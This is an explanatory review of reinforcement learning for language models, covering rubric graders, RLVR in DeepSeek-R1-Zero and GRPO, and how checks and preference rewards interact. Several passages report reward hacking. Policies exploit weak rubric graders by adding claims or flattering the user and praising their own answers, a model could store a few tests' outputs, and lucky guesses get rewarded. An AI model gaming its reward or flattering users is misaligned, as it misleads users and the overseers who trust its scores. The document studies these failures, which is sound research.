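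With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected the grader's credit for a criterion it had only just begun to credit. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credits were for criteria the model's answers did not meet. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

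Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one that described ethanol as polar but never mentioned benzene. In 35%, they gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point.

A better grader didn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the model could easily raise its score by adding claims.

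*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Rubric training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score for covering what questions required from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With a redesigned rubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage was slightly better. Models also learn to flatter the user or praise their own answers, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

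Researchers have tried several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that responses written to a fixed template get less reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither method can supply a criterion that the rubric's writer would never have thought of.

### Borrowing a standard and borrowing a solution

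Critics could reply that a rubric is simply an expert's reasoning in another form, and some rubrics do pass an expert's solution to the model through the reward. Another of Gunjal and colleagues' examples concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric includes the treatment formula, the result of the calculation and the recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate. The policy doesn't receive the rubric as input, but if one of its 16 answers recommends that dose, training reinforces that answer, whether the model worked out the dose or guessed it.

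Suppose a deputy head teacher has spent weeks trying and failing to make a timetable for 40 teachers. She writes a rubric requiring that no teacher is in two rooms at once, every class has five mathematics lessons a week, and nobody works on their day off. She can check any timetable in an afternoon. If a model trained on her rubric produces a timetable that meets every criterion, it has found the solution itself, because she gave it a definition of a good timetable but had no solution to give. But she may have forgotten that some teachers need ten minutes to walk between buildings, and training could then favour timetables that ignore the walk. A rubric author who has never seen a solution is probably more likely to miss such requirements.

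Step marking can also involve either kind of borrowing. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a full reference solution, while Lightman and colleagues' labellers had only the final answer. In an early phase that produced about 5% of their labels, Lightman and colleagues' labellers could write a step themselves if all the model's suggestions were wrong. For the rest, they supplied only a standard for judging the steps the model wrote.

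An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes close to the timetable case. Six language models wrote rubrics for HealthBench prompts without seeing reference answers. Policies trained on these rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written with a reference answer and 23.9% for plain ratings. Rubrics by Qwen 7B, a model the same size as the one being trained, led to a score of 31.9%, about two-thirds of the gain over plain ratings that rubrics written with a reference answer achieved. The test is imperfect because a model may know the answer without seeing a reference, and because the stronger GPT-4o-mini did the grading.

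Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, removed the stronger grader as well. They trained Qwen3 4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each criterion, the judge compared the stories in pairs, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, so that the model couldn't keep exploiting the old ones.

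People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric beat it in 57.5%. On a different writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, and the original scored 77.0. The method also improved the original model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, more than any other training method in the study. Training supplied criteria for judging stories but no stories to imitate, and the judge used in training was only as good a writer as the original model. The improvement therefore relied on the generation–verification gap, meaning that a model can judge writing better than it can produce it.

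Models can also outscore experts when graded by the experts' own standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-graded test of clinical tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version adapted for clinicians scored 59.0. The article doesn't say whether OpenAI used similar rubrics in training. Physicians may write shorter answers than the rubrics reward, so the gap probably overstates the models' advantage in medical judgement.

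## Rewards from automatic checks compared with human preferences

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that the reward model in RLHF is "just a vibe check". He argued that it gives high scores to the kinds of answers raters tend to like, whether or not they solve the problem. He also said developers can't run RLHF for long, because the language model soon learns to exploit the reward model. He wanted reinforcement learning with a real objective, like winning a game, but thought nobody had convincingly shown it working at scale for language models in an open domain. He asked how anyone could objectively score a summary, a joke, or Java code rewritten in Python.

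Developers were soon able to check answers in mathematics and code automatically, though they still have no such check for jokes. The large gains in mathematics and code since late 2024 came mainly from reinforcement learning that uses these checks (RLVR). These gains bear directly on the critics' argument, because no rater chooses between answers during this training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning or preference data. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, code or logic. A program rewarded correct answers and gave an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers avoided learned reward models here because they had seen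 policies exploit them in long training runs.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, leaving aside the reward for tags. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.9, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the method gives no direct credit to individual steps, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out.

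Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% as the single-answer score. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

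The reward had to stay accurate as the policy changed during training. At 512 answers per step, the program graded about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek later used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because policies exploit learned rewards. This fits Karpathy's complaint that RLHF can't be run for long.

No raters at DeepSeek chose between R1-Zero's answers, so their preferences can't explain its improvement. Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek says that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and human feedback had shaped some of those models. The data also contained a great deal of worked reasoning. All of this may explain why reinforcement learning worked so well, but V3-Base had already learned from it when it scored 15.6%, so the rise to 77.9% also required the reinforcement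 learning.

Correct human examples may matter less than expected when a program can check answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into the worked solutions used to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model scored 43.6% after fine-tuning on correct solutions and 13.8% after fine-tuning on solutions that were all corrupted. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), both kinds of model scored about 60%.

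They also fine-tuned the model on just eight short examples of false arithmetic, such as "655 + 115 = 26". After RLVR, it scored 69.3%, compared with 35.0% after RLVR without the fine-tuning. The false sums could teach the model how to lay out an answer, but hardly how to add. This result comes from one small model on easy problems, and the model had learned some arithmetic in pre-training, but its correct reasoning clearly didn't come from the examples people gave it.

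### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

RLVR, like preference training, raises the question of whether it adds an ability or draws out one the model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other models on code and on problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them.

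In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
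| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

Training more than doubled the single-attempt scores, but the base model could solve more of the problems at least once.

The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in repeated attempts, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those. Lucky guesses don't explain much of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

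They concluded that current RLVR stays within the reasoning ability of the base model. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did not have this limit. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

NVIDIA's ProRL, from the same year, instead found that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, as Du, Tang and colleagues note in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Longer training narrowed that range in Yue and colleagues' run, but the run used few problems. With 128 prompts per step, the model went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its own only 1.6 times. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 on new ones. The model was probably learning those particular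 problems, so the narrowing may be due more to repetition than to long training.

### Inside the gain

Several experiments in 2026 examined what RLVR changes. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When the original model instead sampled randomly, with 64 attempts per problem, it solved all 29. It was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and solved 78% of the problems within eight. By any practical standard, training had elicited an ability the model already had. But these were school word problems near the edge of what the model could already do, so they are poor evidence about hard problems.

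Some of the gain was in formatting. In a related experiment, Du and colleagues counted an answer only if it was correct and inside the required tags. A short run of RLVR raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 5.0% to 17.5%, mostly because the model used the tags far more often. The researchers identified patterns in its internal activity that training had strengthened, many of which marked step breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding these patterns to the untrained model raised its score to 19.2%. An automatic check that recognises answers in only one format can therefore reward presentation as well as correctness. A further 2,000 steps of training improved reasoning more, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0% to 40.8%.

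On harder problems, RLVR raised Qwen3 4B's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, measured on 120 AIME problems. To find the token choices responsible, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

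The answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so even four per cent meant that the trained model supplied about 250 tokens to each. It also had to run at every position to show where the models disagreed. The first token taken from the trained model was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. The later choices were harder to replace. Using the base model's own favourite token at the points of disagreement reached only 14.7%, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit.

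Zhang and colleagues tested whether RLVR only makes the base model's likely answers more likely, an effect one could get without training. They sampled from the base model's probabilities raised to the fourth power, which makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. On the easier problems of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RLVR. On the 2024 AIME, it didn't rise at all. The test may slightly understate what this effect can achieve, because the sampling method also left more answers unfinished. Still, the trained model seems to make some decisions that the base model usually wouldn't, even though the base model can write nearly everything that follows from them.

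Borrowing single tokens also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone 61.4%.

### Early checkpoints and chess puzzles

The models in those experiments had all been extensively pre-trained. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RLVR raised the model's single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and its 32-attempt score also rose substantially. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, RLVR still improved the single-attempt score but slightly lowered the 32-attempt score.

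Their explanation is that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning had little left to discover. This may be right for their model, but it can't be the full explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no separate fine-tuning stage either. Qwen2.5's base models were pre-trained on trillions of tokens, which may have included many worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, which gives a base model less chance to catch up. Some of their earliest runs never improved, and the reported scores exclude them.

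Chess allows a more exact test, because a program can judge every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves, then used RLVR on puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move in the solution. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why the larger models' scores with 16 attempts hardly improved.

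If a puzzle needs three moves in a row and a model has a 4% chance of making each one, the model would need about 15,600 attempts on average to solve it. Making each move more likely can therefore make the whole solution practical for the first time.

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Experiment | Starting model | Attempts | Effect of RLVR on problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, competition problems | Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | Fell from 69.1% to 63.9% |
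| Zhang and colleagues, AIME | Qwen3 4B | 16 | Rose from 30.0% to 40.0% |
| Bansal and colleagues, GSM8K | Early 1B checkpoints | 32 | Rose |
| Bansal and colleagues, GSM8K | Same model, after fine-tuning | 32 | Fell slightly |
| Shen and colleagues, chess | Larger models, after fine-tuning | 16 | Almost unchanged |

RLVR looks most like elicitation when the starting model has already seen many similar solutions, the problems are fairly easy, and the test allows hundreds of attempts. It looks more like a new ability when the starting model has had little practice, when a solution combines several unlikely steps, or when nobody would make more than a few dozen attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts should count as practical, and partly about training, since the chess results show both discoveries and losses in the same run.

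The base model still matters. In the chess experiments, the better a model predicted human moves before RLVR, the better it did at puzzles afterwards, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with eight billion parameters began to combine two facts internally only after a trillion tokens of pre-training. Adding such basic skills later took about as much training as pre-training itself. Bansal and colleagues' model needed far less text before RLVR worked, but much of that text was mathematics. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning increased the gain from RLVR more than making the model four times larger did.

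### Both kinds of reward in one model

DeepSeek published R1's scores at each stage of training, which show roughly what each reward did. R1 first learned from a few thousand example conversations, then from automatic checks, then from a larger set of examples. The last stage mixed automatic checks with learned preference rewards. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and IF-Eval tests whether answers follow precise instructions. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges chatbot answers.

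| Test | First examples | Automatic checks | More examples | Checks and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Automatic checks raised both mathematics scores by about 15 points but had little effect on the chat scores. In the final stage, the chat scores rose by 17 to 25 points and the mathematics scores by less than two. The Codeforces rating also rose sharply in the final stage, but most of that stage's 1,700 steps used automatic checks alone, so preferences may not have caused the increase.

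The chat gains probably overstate how much preference training helped users. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, not by people, and collected them using ArenaHard's prompt format. A model trained to score well with one AI judge is likely to score well with another that receives similar instructions.

The order of the training stages matters too. R1 had already made most of its progress in mathematics before it received preference rewards. Tulu 3 received preference training first, which raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics by about 11 points. RLVR then brought further improvements in mathematics and in following instructions. At 70 billion parameters these were smaller, and there was none on GSM8K, where the model already scored 93.5%. The easiest gains may come from whichever reward is used first,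 so neither pipeline allows a fair comparison of the two.

Preference data also helped Tulu 3's RLVR stage indirectly. The training algorithm needs a value model, which estimates how much reward an answer will earn, and the developers started theirs from a reward model trained on preferences. They chose the final eight-billion-parameter model by its scores on two of the tests they reported, which probably inflates the result a little.

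Preference training can also undo some of the benefit of automatic checks. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a slight loss of reasoning ability when NAVER, a Korean technology company, applied RLHF after RLVR. It adds that the developers of Qwen3 had seen a similar pattern. NAVER solved this by putting both kinds of training in every batch, which preserved the gains from each.

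NAVER's result may come from its training settings rather than from a conflict between raters' preferences and good reasoning. Its RLHF stage used a fairly strong KL penalty, measured from the fine-tuned model that preceded RLVR, while its RLVR stage used none. The penalty could therefore have pulled the model back towards the way it reasoned before RLVR, whatever the raters preferred. The reward model also scored only the final response, not the thinking that led to it.

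The two rewards can also affect variety differently. In the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, DPO removed much more variety than the RLVR stage that followed.

Preference training remains useful mainly for qualities that no program measures. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, compared with 83.3% for the finished R1. Much of that improvement came from training on examples. DeepSeek reduced the language switching with a simple count of words in the right language, which required no reward model. Using the count in training made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek judged this acceptable because people prefer readable text.

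### Where automatic checks fail

Most chatbot requests have no answer key. *SARL* (2026) describes the dependence on objective answers as a bottleneck for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found it hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for them. Rubrics extend automatic rewards to some of these tasks, but the policy can exploit the grader.

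An automatic check can also be too weak. Suppose a program should sort any list of numbers, but the tests try only three lists. A model could earn full reward by storing the three sorted lists. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment used a reward based on only two tests, which made programs more convincing but barely more correct. Karpathy criticizes reward models for measuring a substitute for the real objective, and the same criticism applies to a check with too few tests.

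Even a reliable answer key rewards lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses will include four right answers on average. GRPO would give each of those answers, and whatever reasoning the model wrote with it, the advantage of +1.7 calculated above.

Something like this may happen when a model has seen the questions before. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examined a model trained with reinforcement learning on medical exam questions that it had seen in an earlier stage of training. Among correct answers, its explanations were worse than those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The paper attributes this to the model having learned a shortcut for retrieving the answer. The model's score does not reflect this problem, but a doctor reading the explanations might notice it.

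In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean are a partial remedy because they reject a right answer if the reasoning behind it is invalid. They work only on statements that someone has translated into formal language, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.
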